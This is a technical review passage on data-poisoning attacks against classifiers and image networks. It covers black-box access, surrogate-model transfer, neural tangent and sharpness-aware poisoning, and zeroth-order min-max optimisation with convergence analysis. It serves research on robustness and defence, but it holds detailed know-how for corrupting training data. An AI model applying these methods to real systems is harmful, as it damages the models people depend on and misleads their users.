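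The attack did less damage to every victim when the learner led, and the drop for the convolutional network was less than half as large. Over three runs with the attacker leading, the standard deviation was at most 0.07 points, so the differences are probably not noise. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the defender moves first, even without a specific defence.

That conclusion depends on what happened after the attack. In the paper's experiments, the victim is usually retrained from scratch on the finished poisoned data. If that was also done here, the learner moved last in both cases, and the order affected only how the attacker produced the samples. The experiment would then show that an attacker does better by planning for retraining, but not that a learner can protect itself by moving first.

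A related test by Lu and colleagues also suggests that planning for retraining matters. When the victim stayed fixed while the attacker optimised the samples, accuracy fell by only 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. The drops grew to 2.38 and 1.01 when the victim took one step for each attacker step. The usual 20 victim steps per attacker step produced the attacker-led results in the table. The largest drops, 3.06 and 1.71, came from 20 attacker steps per victim step, but this took ten times as much computation as the usual ratio.

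## What black-box access means, and whether it rules out gradients

An attacker who moves first has to predict how the learner will respond to the poisoned data. A white-box attacker can compute this response because they know the model, the loss and the training data. A black-box attacker has less information, and papers differ on how much they assume is available.

### Four kinds of access

In the broadest form of black-box access, the attacker can choose any perturbation $\delta$ and parameters $\theta$ and receive the value of $g(\delta,\theta)$. An employee or outside tester might have this access if they could run the learner's loss function without seeing its code or data. Each query takes little compute because it involves no training. In the synthetic test of Liu and colleagues, a query takes about 70,000 multiplications, one for each feature of each training sample, which a laptop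 can do in a fraction of a millisecond.

Other attackers can submit data, wait for the learner to retrain, and measure the new model's test loss. For example, someone who reports spam to a regularly updated filter could keep a set of labelled messages and check how the filter scores them after each update. Each query requires a full training run. The learner does the computation, but the attacker has to wait for the next update and risks exposing the poisoned samples. The measurements are also noisy, because other people's data change between updates. Hapuarachchi and Xiong mention Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on whatever dataset a customer supplies and hides the architecture. Researchers have used it to test poisoned data, and an attacker who expected the victim to use it could pay for trial runs.

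Far more people can query a finished model. Any customer of a prediction service can send it inputs and receive labels or probabilities, often for a small fee. But all these predictions come from a single $\theta$, so an attacker cannot learn from them how $\theta$ would change if the training data changed. The predictions are useful mainly for imitating the model, since the attacker can use them to label their own samples.

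Finally, an attacker may be unable to query the model at all. Anyone who posts data on the web and never learns who trained on it is in this position. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, consider this the most realistic case. Their black-box attacker knows which features the model uses, but not its training data or what type of classifier it is.

### One-sided and two-sided black boxes

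Liu and colleagues define a black box by what the attacker can query. In the general problem $\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$, the black box is *one-sided* if the attacker can compute gradients with respect to the inner variable, $y$, but gets only function values as $x$ changes. It is *two-sided* if the attacker gets only function values for both variables.

Their one-sided example is an evasion attack, in which a single perturbation $x$ has to fool several image classifiers. The inner variable is a set of weights on the classifiers, and maximising over it gives more weight to those that the perturbation fools least. The attacker cannot differentiate through the classifiers, but can compute the gradient with respect to the weights after measuring the losses, because the objective is a weighted sum of those losses plus a known penalty.

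In poisoning, $\delta$ is the outer variable and $\theta$ the inner one. Liu and colleagues treat the problem as two-sided because the attacker has "no knowledge on the training objective and the benign training data". However, their algorithm queries $g$ at parameters the attacker chooses, and $g$ includes the loss on that same benign data. The attacker uses the returned values to update $\delta$ and $\theta$ alternately, and so trains its own copy of the victim's model.

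An ordinary victim is unlikely to let an attacker choose model parameters and see how well they fit the training data. A spam filter, for example, does not offer its users such queries. The closest real case is probably an authorised tester who has a sealed evaluation program. The method would also suit someone who has the training code but cannot differentiate it, and Liu and colleagues do mention gradients that are unavailable or tedious to compute, but that person would already have the data.

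An attacker with these queries would not stay ignorant of the benign data for long, either. For logistic regression, subtracting the loss at $-\theta$ from the loss at $\theta$ gives

$$g(0,\theta)-g(0,-\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-2t_i)\,z_i^{\top}\theta$$

The penalty cancels because it is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest, the two queries give the exact average of that feature, with its sign flipped for samples with label 1. In the three-sample training set, the losses at $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$ are 0.314 and 1.314. Subtracting the second from the first gives $-1$, which is the correct average. With 100 features, 200 such queries give all the averages, which show how each feature relates to the label.

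Other papers use "black-box" for attackers with quite different access. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) considers an attacker who makes unlearnable examples and has the training data but does not know the model.

| Black-box attacker in | Clean training data | Type of model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Values of $g$ at any $\delta$ and $\theta$ |
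| Demontis and colleagues | Unknown, but similar samples available | Unknown | None |
| Yuan and Wu | Known | Unknown | None |

### The argument for gradient-free methods

Black-box access seems to force the attacker to use gradient-free methods. To improve a perturbation efficiently, the attacker needs a derivative that shows which way to move it. In the min-max version this is the derivative of $g$, and in the bilevel version it is the derivative of the trained model's test loss. A black box returns only values, so the attacker must either estimate the derivative from differences between values or use a search that needs no derivative, such as a genetic algorithm.

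Function values alone do not determine a derivative. Suppose an attacker has queried an objective at $\delta=2$ and $\delta=3$. Adding a multiple of $(\delta-2)(\delta-3)$ to the objective leaves both values unchanged but can change the slope at $\delta=2$ by any amount. The same is true for any finite number of queries, because the added term can include a factor for each queried point.

This assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the form of the objective. In the small regression, the training loss is $g(\delta,\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+\rho\,\delta^2\theta^2$. If the attacker knows this formula but not $\rho$, a single query at $\delta=2$ and $\theta=1$ returns $4\rho=0.6$, so $\rho=0.15$. The attacker can then compute every derivative exactly, including the hypergradient.

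Attackers rarely know a real learner's objective this precisely, but they can often approximate it by collecting similar data and training their own model. They can then compute gradients on this *surrogate* with any white-box method, including metagradients. The main objection to the argument is therefore that an attacker can use gradients without getting any from the victim. This works only if the poison *transfers*, meaning that poison computed for the surrogate also harms the victim.

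### When a surrogate's gradients should help

Demontis and colleagues derive a simple condition for transfer. Let $a$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the perturbation, and $\hat a$ the corresponding gradient for the surrogate. Both are hypergradients. Suppose the perturbation can have a total length of at most $r$ and the loss is roughly linear over that distance. The surrogate attacker moves a distance $r$ along $\hat a$, which raises the victim's loss by

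$$r\,\frac{\hat a^{\top}a}{\lVert\hat a\rVert_2}=r\,\lVert a\rVert_2\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain $r\lVert a\rVert_2$, so the cosine is the share of the damage that transfers. At an angle of 60 degrees, half of it does.

The condition changes somewhat when the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker then moves every feature by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. If the victim's gradient is $(3,1)$ and the surrogate's is $(1,-2)$, the cosine is only 0.14. But the attacker still gets half the possible gain, $(3-1)\varepsilon$ out of $4\varepsilon$, because the surrogate has the wrong sign only for the second feature, which matters less.

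The linear approximation can mislead when perturbations are large. Suppose a learner estimates a mean, all the clean samples lie at 0.5, and the attacker can place 10% of the data at any point $x$ between $-2$ and 2. The test loss is $0.01(x-0.5)^2$, so the worst attack is $x=-2$, with a loss of 0.0625. The attacker wrongly infers from its own sample that the clean data lie at $-0.5$, so the worst attack on its surrogate is $x=2$. At a starting point of $x=0$, the surrogate's gradient and the victim's point in opposite directions, and the linear approximation implies that moving toward $x=2$ will lower the victim's loss. But moving all the way to $x=2$ raises the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0225, about a third of the maximum. An attacker who could make the victim retrain twice, once with each extreme, would discover that $x=-2$ does more damage.

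An attacker without white-box access cannot check the alignment in advance, since that requires the victim's gradient. They have to rely on what has worked in experiments.

### How well poison transfers

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 clean training samples, 1,000 validation samples to guide the attack and 1,000 test samples. They added at most 125 poisoned samples, or 20% of the enlarged training set, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The surrogates were support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation.

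Poison generally transferred best when the surrogate's regularisation was similar to the victim's. The exception was poison from strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general. In some cases, poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than a white-box attack on the victim. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which gradient ascent can find a better local maximum.

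Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were fairly resistant to the poison. So were neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit the odd-looking poisoned samples without changing their other predictions. They did not compute poison on a neural network because they considered doing so efficiently an open problem.

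Yuan and Wu addressed this problem with a surrogate that represents a whole class of neural networks. As the layers of a network become very wide, its average prediction during training approaches a formula that does not involve the individual parameters:

$$\hat t_{\text{val}}=K_{vd}\,K_{dd}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{dd}\tau}\big)\,t_{\text{train}}$$

Here $K_{dd}$ contains a similarity score for each pair of training samples, and $K_{vd}$ contains one for each pairing of a validation sample with a training sample. The function that produces these scores is called the *neural tangent kernel*. The vector $t_{\text{train}}$ holds the training labels, $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the training time. The perturbation affects the predictions only through the similarity scores, so the attacker can differentiate the formula directly instead of unrolling a training run. But $K_{dd}$ grows with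 the square of the number of training samples, so the perturbations for CIFAR-10 were computed in blocks of 4,000 images. This took about five hours, compared with five to seven days for an earlier attack called DeepConfuse.

Perturbing every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 91.92% to 33.29%, and that of DenseNet-121, another image network, from 92.71% to 37.79%. These are the attack's best results across six values of $\tau$ for one surrogate. With the other five values, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 34.74% to 81.45%. The best $\tau$ also varied between victims, so an attacker who can't query the victim could choose a poor value.

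In their 2026 review, Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images protected by different methods. It reached 55.32% accuracy with the neural tangent attack, but only 40.21% with DeepConfuse and 30.76% with error-minimising noise. They do not classify the last two as black-box attacks, because each computes its perturbations on one predetermined network. Evidently, a method can do considerable damage to an unknown model even if it was not designed to. But the comparison may favour methods whose surrogate network happened to resemble ResNet-50.

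*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this resemblance matters. Even a victim with the surrogate's architecture can end up with different parameters. He, Xu and colleagues therefore shift the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the poison most, then optimise the poison against the shifted model. Poison that still works on the shifted model is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen. They computed error-minimising noise for all CIFAR-10 training images on a ResNet-18, with and without this step, and trained various networks on the poisoned images. The table gives test accuracy.

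| Victim | Error-minimising noise | With the sharpness-aware step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| VGG11 | 35.3% | 20.2% |
| Vision transformer | 40.6% | 36.5% |

The poison worked almost as well on MobileNetV2 as on the surrogate's own architecture, but much less well on the vision transformer, which has a quite different design. The transformer had also been pre-trained, so it may have relied on features it had already learned. The training method also mattered. A ResNet-18 trained with Mix-Up, a common technique that blends pairs of images, had an accuracy of 36.7% even with the sharpness-aware step.

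As with other unlearnable examples, the effect largely disappeared when part of the training set was clean. ResNet-18 reached 83.7% accuracy with the improved noise on 80% of the images and 90.0% with it on half, against 94.8% on clean data. The strongest evidence of transfer between neural networks therefore concerns owners who control the whole training set. For attackers who control a small share, most of the evidence comes from the simple classifiers of Demontis and colleagues. Lu and colleagues found that white-box attacks on neural networks are also weak at small shares, so the lack of damage from black-box attacks at those shares does not show that surrogates are the problem.

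### When gradient-free methods are necessary

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute exact gradients of the victim's objective unless they know its form, but they can still use gradients in an attack. An attacker who cannot query the victim, or who sees only predictions from a finished model, cannot run a gradient-free search on the victim's objective because they receive no values that depend on the perturbation $\delta$. Their options are a surrogate or a heuristic such as BetaPoisoning.

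Gradient-free methods are most useful to an attacker who can obtain such values but cannot build a good surrogate. The attacker may know too little about the data, or the victim may be a random forest, whose loss has no usable gradient. These methods need many queries. The simplest way to estimate a gradient over 100 features, changing one feature at a time, takes 101 training runs per step if every query requires retraining. Querying $g$ directly takes far less computation, and Liu and colleagues assume this kind of access.

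In their main poisoning experiment, Liu and colleagues compared their method with a white-box version of it and with another gradient-free method, but not with a surrogate attack, so the experiment cannot show that the attacker had to do without gradients. A surrogate attack would probably do well on that task if the attacker could draw similar samples, because the data are simple and the victim is a logistic regression whose loss has a single minimum.

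An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using a surrogate to produce a few candidate perturbations, then choosing between them with a small number of queries. In the mean-estimation example, the surrogate would correctly identify the two extremes as the candidates, and two retraining queries would show which is better.

### Why defenders assume a white-box attacker

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the learner's algorithm and clean training data. They concede that this may seem generous, but argue that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that determined attackers can often work out a system's details. The warning against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. Evidence that poison transfers between models supports it, because hiding the model offers little protection if poison computed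 on a different one works nearly as well.

Kerckhoffs allowed for one secret, the key, but training data are poorly suited to that role. A good key is random and easy to replace, whereas training data often come from public sources and resemble other data of the same kind. In evasion experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on 1,180 images as on 5,900, even though none of these images came from the victim's training set.

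Defenders also need to know the worst case. A white-box attacker can submit anything that a black-box attacker with the same budget could, so a proven limit on white-box damage also applies to black-box attacks. A defence that withstands one black-box attack may still fail against another.

A white-box attack that fails does not establish such a limit either. Demontis and colleagues describe white-box attacks as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage, but some of their surrogate attacks exceeded those bounds. To rule out stronger attacks, a defender needs a mathematical bound, such as the one from Steinhardt and colleagues, and evidence that its assumptions hold.

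The white-box assumption can also make a defender too cautious. Protecting against the worst-case attack may reduce accuracy on clean data, even if no real attacker knows enough to carry it out. To estimate the damage a particular attacker is likely to do, experimenters have to give the simulated attacker the same data, queries and budget as the real one.

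## Attacking from loss values alone: gradient estimates and the ZO-Min-Max algorithm

An attacker who can query the poisoned training loss $g(\delta,\theta)$ but cannot differentiate it can still estimate its gradient. They shift the variables slightly in a random direction, measure how much the loss changes, and combine many such measurements. Liu and colleagues proposed ZO-Min-Max, an attack that uses these estimates to alternately update the perturbation and the model parameters. "ZO" stands for zeroth-order, meaning that the method uses function values and no derivatives.

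### Estimating a gradient from differences

Let $h(x)$ be any function of $d$ variables. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, a vector of length 1 with every direction equally likely, and computes

$$\hat\nabla h(x)=\frac{d}{\mu}\big[h(x+\mu u)-h(x)\big]\,u$$

The small distance $\mu$ is the *smoothing parameter*. The bracket divided by $\mu$ is roughly the slope of $h$ in the direction $u$, and multiplying by $u$ turns this slope into a vector. The factor $d$ corrects the vector's size, because its average over random directions is only about $1/d$ of the gradient.

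One direction gives a poor estimate, so the attacker averages over $q$ of them. If $h$ is itself an average over training samples, the attacker can also save computation by using a random mini-batch of $b$ samples:

$$\hat\nabla h(x)=\frac{1}{bq}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{d}{\mu}\big[h_j(x+\mu u_i)-h_j(x)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $h_j$ is the loss on sample $j$. Both losses in each bracket must come from the same sample. If the black box picked new samples for every query, the random difference between their losses, divided by a tiny $\mu$, would be much larger than the slope being estimated.

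For example, in the small regression, the attacker shifts 15% of the inputs by $\delta$. After training, the poisoned training loss is $h(\delta)=0.15\delta^2/(1+0.15\delta^2)$, which equals 0.1304 at $\delta=1$. With one variable there are only two directions, up and down. The table uses $\mu=0.1$.

| Direction $u$ | Loss at the shifted point | Change in loss | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
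| $+1$ | 0.1536 | 0.0232 | 0.2318 |
| $-1$ | 0.1083 | −0.0221 | 0.2210 |

The mean of the two estimates is 0.2264, and the true slope is 0.2268. The difference comes from smoothing, not chance. The estimator is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the average of $h$ over all points within a distance $\mu$. In this example, the smoothed function's value at 1 is the average of $h$ from 0.9 to 1.1, and its slope there is exactly 0.2264.

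A smaller $\mu$ reduces this bias but requires more precise loss values. Suppose the black box rounds losses to three decimals. With $\mu=0.1$, the two estimates become 0.24 and 0.22, which are still usable. With $\mu=0.001$, they become 1 and 0.

A finite $\mu$ also helps the attacker move away from the clean data, where the exact slope is zero. The estimated slope there is 0.015 or $-0.015$, depending on the direction drawn, and following either estimate raises the loss.

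### How noisy the estimates are

Liu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error, measured from the gradient of the smoothed function, is at most

$$\frac{2\eta^2}{b}+\frac{4d\eta^2+\mu^2L^2d^2}{q}$$

where $\eta^2$ is an upper limit on the squared length of the gradient for any sample, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. If $\mu$ is at most $1/\sqrt d$, the bound is of order $1/b+d/q$.

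The $1/b$ term comes from the mini-batch and the $d/q$ term from the random directions. In the main poisoning experiment, $\delta$ and $\theta$ each have 100 entries, the batch size $b$ is 100 and the number of directions $q$ is 5. The mini-batch contributes $0.02\eta^2$ to the bound and the directions at least $80\eta^2$, so larger batches would barely lower it.

If the loss is nearly linear over the distance $\mu$, the expected squared error from the directions is $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the gradient, or 19.8 times at these settings. The error is therefore typically more than four times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 77 degrees away from it. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 100 features, the estimate has the right sign for any one feature only about 59% of the time.

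The attacker can use such poor estimates by taking small steps. The errors of successive steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the true gradient changes slowly, so its contributions add up. After 20 steps with five directions each, the attacker has sampled 100 directions, and the accumulated gradient is about as large as the accumulated error. After 2,000 steps it is ten times as large, if the gradient has stayed roughly the same.

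The factor $d$ arises because the attacker doesn't know the form of the loss. For logistic regression with a shared shift, each corrupted sample contributes $(p-t)\theta$ to the gradient with respect to $\delta$, so the whole gradient is a multiple of $\theta$. The attacker chose $\theta$ and knows it. An attacker who also knew the type of model could therefore get the gradient from two loss evaluations, one at $\delta$ and one a small distance away along $\theta$, instead of six.

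### One step of ZO-Min-Max

The algorithm starts from some $\delta$ and $\theta$ and repeats the following step:

1. Evaluate $g$ on a mini-batch at the current $\delta$ and $\theta$, and at $q$ points where $\delta$ has moved a distance $\mu$ in a random direction. Combine the values into an estimate of the gradient with respect to $\delta$.
2. Move $\delta$ uphill along this estimate, with step size $\alpha$.
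3. Project $\delta$ back into the allowed range by replacing any entry above $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ and any entry below $-\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$.
4. Estimate the gradient with respect to $\theta$ in the same way, using the new $\delta$.
5. Move $\theta$ downhill along this estimate, with step size $\beta$, and project it too if it has a limit.

In symbols,

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{proj}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\hat\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta,\theta)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\operatorname{proj}\big(\theta-\beta\,\hat\nabla_\theta\, g(\delta,\theta)\big)$$

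Suppose the attacker starts the regression at $\delta=1$ and $\theta=1$, with $\mu=0.1$ and both step sizes equal to 0.25, and draws $+1$ as the random direction each time. Moving $\delta$ to 1.1 raises the loss from 0.15 to 0.1815, so the estimated slope is 0.315 and $\delta$ becomes 1.079. This is within the limit of 2, so the projection changes nothing. At the new $\delta$, moving $\theta$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the loss from 0.1746 to 0.2212, so the estimated slope is 0.467 and $\theta$ falls to 0.883.

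Training to convergence at this $\delta$ would give $\theta=0.851$, so a single step has covered most of the distance to that value using four loss values. When the algorithm stops, the attacker keeps $\delta$ and discards $\theta$, because the real learner will train its own parameters on the poisoned data.

### One loop or two

ZO-Min-Max is a *single-loop* method because it takes one step in $\theta$ for every step in $\delta$. In the *nested* alternative, the attacker treats the training loss after full training as a function of $\delta$ alone and retrains the model for every query.

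The published run had 50,000 steps. Each step estimates two gradients, and each estimate takes six loss evaluations on a mini-batch of 100 samples, one at the current point and five at shifted points. That is 12 evaluations per step and 600,000 in all, equivalent to about 86,000 passes over the 700 training samples. A nested attack with the same number of steps and directions would need six full retrainings per step, or 300,000 in all. If the attacker can train only by querying loss values, each retraining would take many evaluations.

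Danskin's theorem lets the attacker train $\theta$ for the current $\delta$ and then keep it fixed while estimating the gradient with respect to $\delta$, so one retraining per step is enough. *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) analyses a method of this type called ZO-GDMSA. It takes many steps in the inner variable for each step in the outer one, starting each time from the previous inner solution.

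The single loop takes less computation because it updates $\delta$ before $\theta$ has finished training, but this distorts the gradient for $\delta$. The method relies on $\delta$ changing slowly enough for $\theta$ to catch up. Liu and colleagues compared the two designs on an evasion problem whose inner problem has an exact solution. The nested method improved faster at first, but both reached almost the same loss.

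If every query requires retraining, the min-max simplification saves almost no computation. After retraining, measuring the model's validation loss takes only one more pass over held-out data, and the estimator works equally well on that loss. In the regression at $\delta=1$, the two directions give estimates of 0.0659 and 0.0528 for the slope of the test loss. Their mean is 0.0593, and the true hypergradient is 0.0592. The simplification is useful mainly to a single-loop attacker, because it lets $\delta$ and $\theta$ share one objective.

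### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues analyse ZO-Min-Max under these assumptions, stated here for $g$ instead of $-g$:

- For every fixed $\delta$, the loss $g$ is *strongly convex* in $\theta$, which means that it curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate in every direction.
- The gradients have bounded length, and they change at a bounded rate as $\delta$ and $\theta$ move. The second property is called *smoothness*.
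- Both $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay within bounded convex sets.

The loss can be any smooth function of $\delta$. Requiring $\theta$ to stay in a bounded set is harmless for logistic regression with a penalty, because the trained parameters have bounded norm anyway.

The theorem measures progress by how far $\delta$ and $\theta$ would move if they took one more step with exact gradients and then returned to their allowed sets. Dividing each move by its step size gives a vector $G$, which is zero exactly at a stationary point. If the attacker runs $T$ steps, picks one of the resulting pairs at random, and keeps $\mu$ below $1/(d\sqrt T)$, then

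$$\mathbb E\,\lVert G\rVert^2=O\!\left(\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq\right)$$

Only the first term shrinks as the attack runs longer. The other two depend on the batch size and the number of directions, so the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary stochastic gradient methods can have the same limitation.

An attack that reaches a stationary point exactly may still do no harm. In the regression, $\delta=0$ with $\theta=1$ is a stationary point because both slopes are zero there, but it is also the clean dataset with the correctly trained model. An attack that changed nothing would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

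The starting point can also affect where the attack ends. In the version of the regression where every corrupted sample has input 1 and label 1, $\delta=-2$ and $\delta=2$ are both stationary points. An attacker who starts with a small positive shift ends at 2, which does more damage even though $-2$ leaves a higher training loss.

### Does the theorem cover the published attack?

At the published settings, $1/T$ is 0.00002, $1/b$ is 0.01 and $d/q$ is 20. Reducing the $d/q$ term to the size of $1/b$ would take 10,000 directions per estimate and raise the number of evaluations per step from 12 to 20,002.

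The constants hidden in the $O$ notation make the problem worse. The full bound includes twice the squared error of the gradient estimate for $\theta$, which contributes at least $8d\eta^2/q$, or $160\eta^2$ with five directions. But the theorem assumes that each gradient has a squared length of at most $\eta^2$, and projection cannot make a step longer, so $\lVert G\rVert^2$ is at most $2\eta^2$ everywhere, including at the starting point. The theorem therefore gives no information about the result with five directions, and could give some only with more than $4d=400$.

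The published step sizes also fall outside the theorem's limits, which depend on the strong convexity of $g$ in $\theta$. The penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ has a curvature of $2\lambda$, which is 0.002 for $\lambda=0.001$. The logistic loss adds almost no curvature where predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so only the 0.002 is guaranteed everywhere. If both smoothness constants in the theorem are 1, $\beta$ must be below 0.0001 and $\alpha$ below about $7\times10^{-11}$. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.02$. With $\alpha$ below the theorem's limit, $\delta$ would hardly move in 50,000 steps.

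The *condition number*, $\kappa$, is the smoothness divided by the strong convexity. When it is large, the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The learner must take steps small enough for the sharply curved directions, so it makes slow progress along the flat ones. With a smoothness of 1, $\kappa$ is 500. The true value is probably higher, because large perturbations increase the curvature. If the attacker shifts every feature of 15% of the samples up or down by 2, the curvature at $\theta=0$ reaches about 15 in the direction of the shift, and $\kappa$ is about 7,600.

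An, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Faster Zeroth-Order Minimax Optimization*, put the total cost of ZO-Min-Max at order

$$\kappa^6\,d\,\gamma^{-6}$$

where $d$ now counts the entries of $\delta$ and $\theta$ together, and $\gamma$ is the target accuracy, meaning the largest acceptable length of $G$. (Papers in this field write $\varepsilon$ for the accuracy, which here already means the perturbation bound.) The power of $\gamma$ follows from the convergence rate. To bring the squared length of $G$ down to $\gamma^2$, the attacker needs about $\gamma^{-2}$ steps, $\gamma^{-2}$ samples per batch and $d\gamma^{-2}$ directions. Each step evaluates every direction on every sample, so the three numbers multiply.

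With $\kappa=500$, the factor $\kappa^6$ alone is about $1.6\times10^{16}$. For $d=200$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives $3\times10^{24}$ evaluations if the hidden constant is 1. In the same units, the published run used $6\times10^{7}$. The formula is an upper limit that has to cover the hardest loss function satisfying the assumptions, so the attack may need far fewer evaluations in practice. But any success with as few as the published run used has to come from properties of the problem that the theory leaves out.

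### Bayesian optimisation and evolution strategies

*Bayesian optimisation* gets more information from each query by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the loss values collected so far. The model predicts the loss at every untested point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm then picks the next query where a high loss seems likely or the uncertainty is large. Liu and colleagues compare ZO-Min-Max with STABLEOPT, a min-max version of Bayesian optimisation from 2018.

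This approach needs no derivatives, so it works even if the loss isn't differentiable. It also searches the whole range of $\delta$, whereas gradient steps stay near their starting point. But a standard Gaussian process stores a number for every pair of past queries, which would be $3.6\times10^{11}$ numbers after 600,000 queries. Fitting the model and choosing the next point also take so much computation that the method rarely scales beyond a few variables, as Liu and colleagues note. It would best suit an attacker who has to wait for the victim to retrain after each query and can describe the perturbation with a few numbers.

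*Coevolutionary* algorithms keep two populations, one of perturbations and one of models, and score each against the other. They can cycle forever in games without a Nash equilibrium, such as the mean-estimation example with a shared shift, where the best perturbation keeps switching between 2 and $-2$. ZO-Min-Max avoids this cycle because it takes small steps. At $\delta=2$ the loss is still increasing in $\delta$, so the projection keeps $\delta$ at 2.

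An *evolution strategy* samples points around the current perturbation and moves towards those with higher losses, much like the random-direction estimator. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 method that used one for the outer variable and did better than coevolution in experiments, but had no convergence guarantee. They also mention COBYLA, an older solver that fits simple models to function values. The version in a standard Python library accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than the number of values in one image from the ImageNet photograph collection.

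Plain random search wastes most of its queries when there are many features. If the loss is linear in $\delta$ and equally sensitive to all 100 features, the best of 2,000 random choices of signs would achieve only about a third of the possible increase. Solla and Royset's random search on their regression also tried 2,000 points and fell short of their solver by a similar margin.

### Later methods for the min-max problem

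Much of the later progress came from using evaluations more efficiently. Wang and colleagues pair each random direction with its own sample instead of evaluating every direction on every sample. This reduces the evaluations per step from about $d\gamma^{-4}$ to $d\gamma^{-2}$, and the total from $\gamma^{-6}$ to $\gamma^{-4}$.

When the attacker can evaluate the exact loss on the full training set, Wang and colleagues reduce the total to $\gamma^{-2}$. They use $2(d+6)$ directions, or 212 for 100 variables, which keeps the expected squared length of the estimate to at most three times that of the true gradient, plus a term that vanishes with $\mu$. The noise therefore shrinks as the gradient approaches zero, and the algorithm can reach a stationary point instead of a neighbourhood of one.

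This result does not carry over directly to poisoning, because Wang and colleagues leave the outer variable unbounded. A poisoning attacker must keep $\delta$ within a bound and often ends up at that bound, where the gradient is not zero. In the regression at $\delta=2$, the training loss still rises at a rate of 0.234, so the noise would remain in a similar problem with many features.

Wang and colleagues also show the benefit of the nested design. Their bound grows with $\kappa^5$ when the algorithm takes one inner step per outer step, but only roughly with $\kappa^2$ when it takes about $\kappa\log(1/\gamma)$ inner steps. For $\kappa=500$, that is a difference of a factor of about $10^8$.

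An and colleagues' method, ZO-GDEGA, keeps a single loop but updates the inner variable with an *extragradient* step. In the poisoning problem, the algorithm takes a trial step in $\theta$, estimates the gradient at the trial point, and uses that estimate to update $\theta$ from its value before the trial step. This makes the updates less likely to overshoot.

ZO-GDEGA also works with larger values of $\mu$. According to An and colleagues, the theory for ZO-Min-Max requires $\mu$ to be of order $\gamma/(\kappa^3d)$, where $d$ is the number of entries in one variable. If the constant is 1, this is about $10^{-11}$ for $\kappa=500$, $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$. Any rounding of the loss values would ruin a gradient estimate made with such a small $\mu$. For the same parameter values and constant, ZO-GDEGA allows a $\mu$ of 0.001 for $\delta$ and 0.00004 for $\theta$.

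The table lists the main bounds, where $d_\delta$ and $d_\theta$ are the numbers of entries in $\delta$ and $\theta$. The last column sets both to 100, $\kappa$ to 500, $\gamma$ to 0.1 and all other constants to 1. Acc-ZOMDA speeds up the search with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. ZO-AGP adds a penalty on the inner variable and gradually reduces the penalty.

| Method | Loss in $\theta$ | Loss values | Order of the bound | Example |
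|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-Min-Max | Strongly convex | Mini-batch | $\kappa^6d\gamma^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{24}$ |
| Acc-ZOMDA | Strongly convex | Mini-batch | $\kappa^{4.5}d^{3/4}\gamma^{-3}$ | $7\times10^{16}$ |
| ZO-GDEGA | Strongly convex | Mini-batch | $\kappa^2(d_\delta+\kappa d_\theta)\gamma^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{14}$ |
| ZO-GDMSA, stochastic version | Strongly convex | Mini-batch | $\kappa\big(d_\delta+\kappa d_\theta\log\tfrac1\gamma\big)\gamma^{-4}$ | $6\times10^{11}$ |
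| ZO-GDEGA | Convex | Mini-batch | $d_\delta\gamma^{-6}+d_\theta\gamma^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{10}$ |
| ZO-AGP | Convex | Exact | $d\gamma^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| ZO-GDEGA | Convex | Exact | $d\gamma^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{8}$ |

An and colleagues compare only single-loop methods in their table, so they omit ZO-GDMSA, whose 2020 bound has a smaller power of $\kappa$ than their own mini-batch bound.

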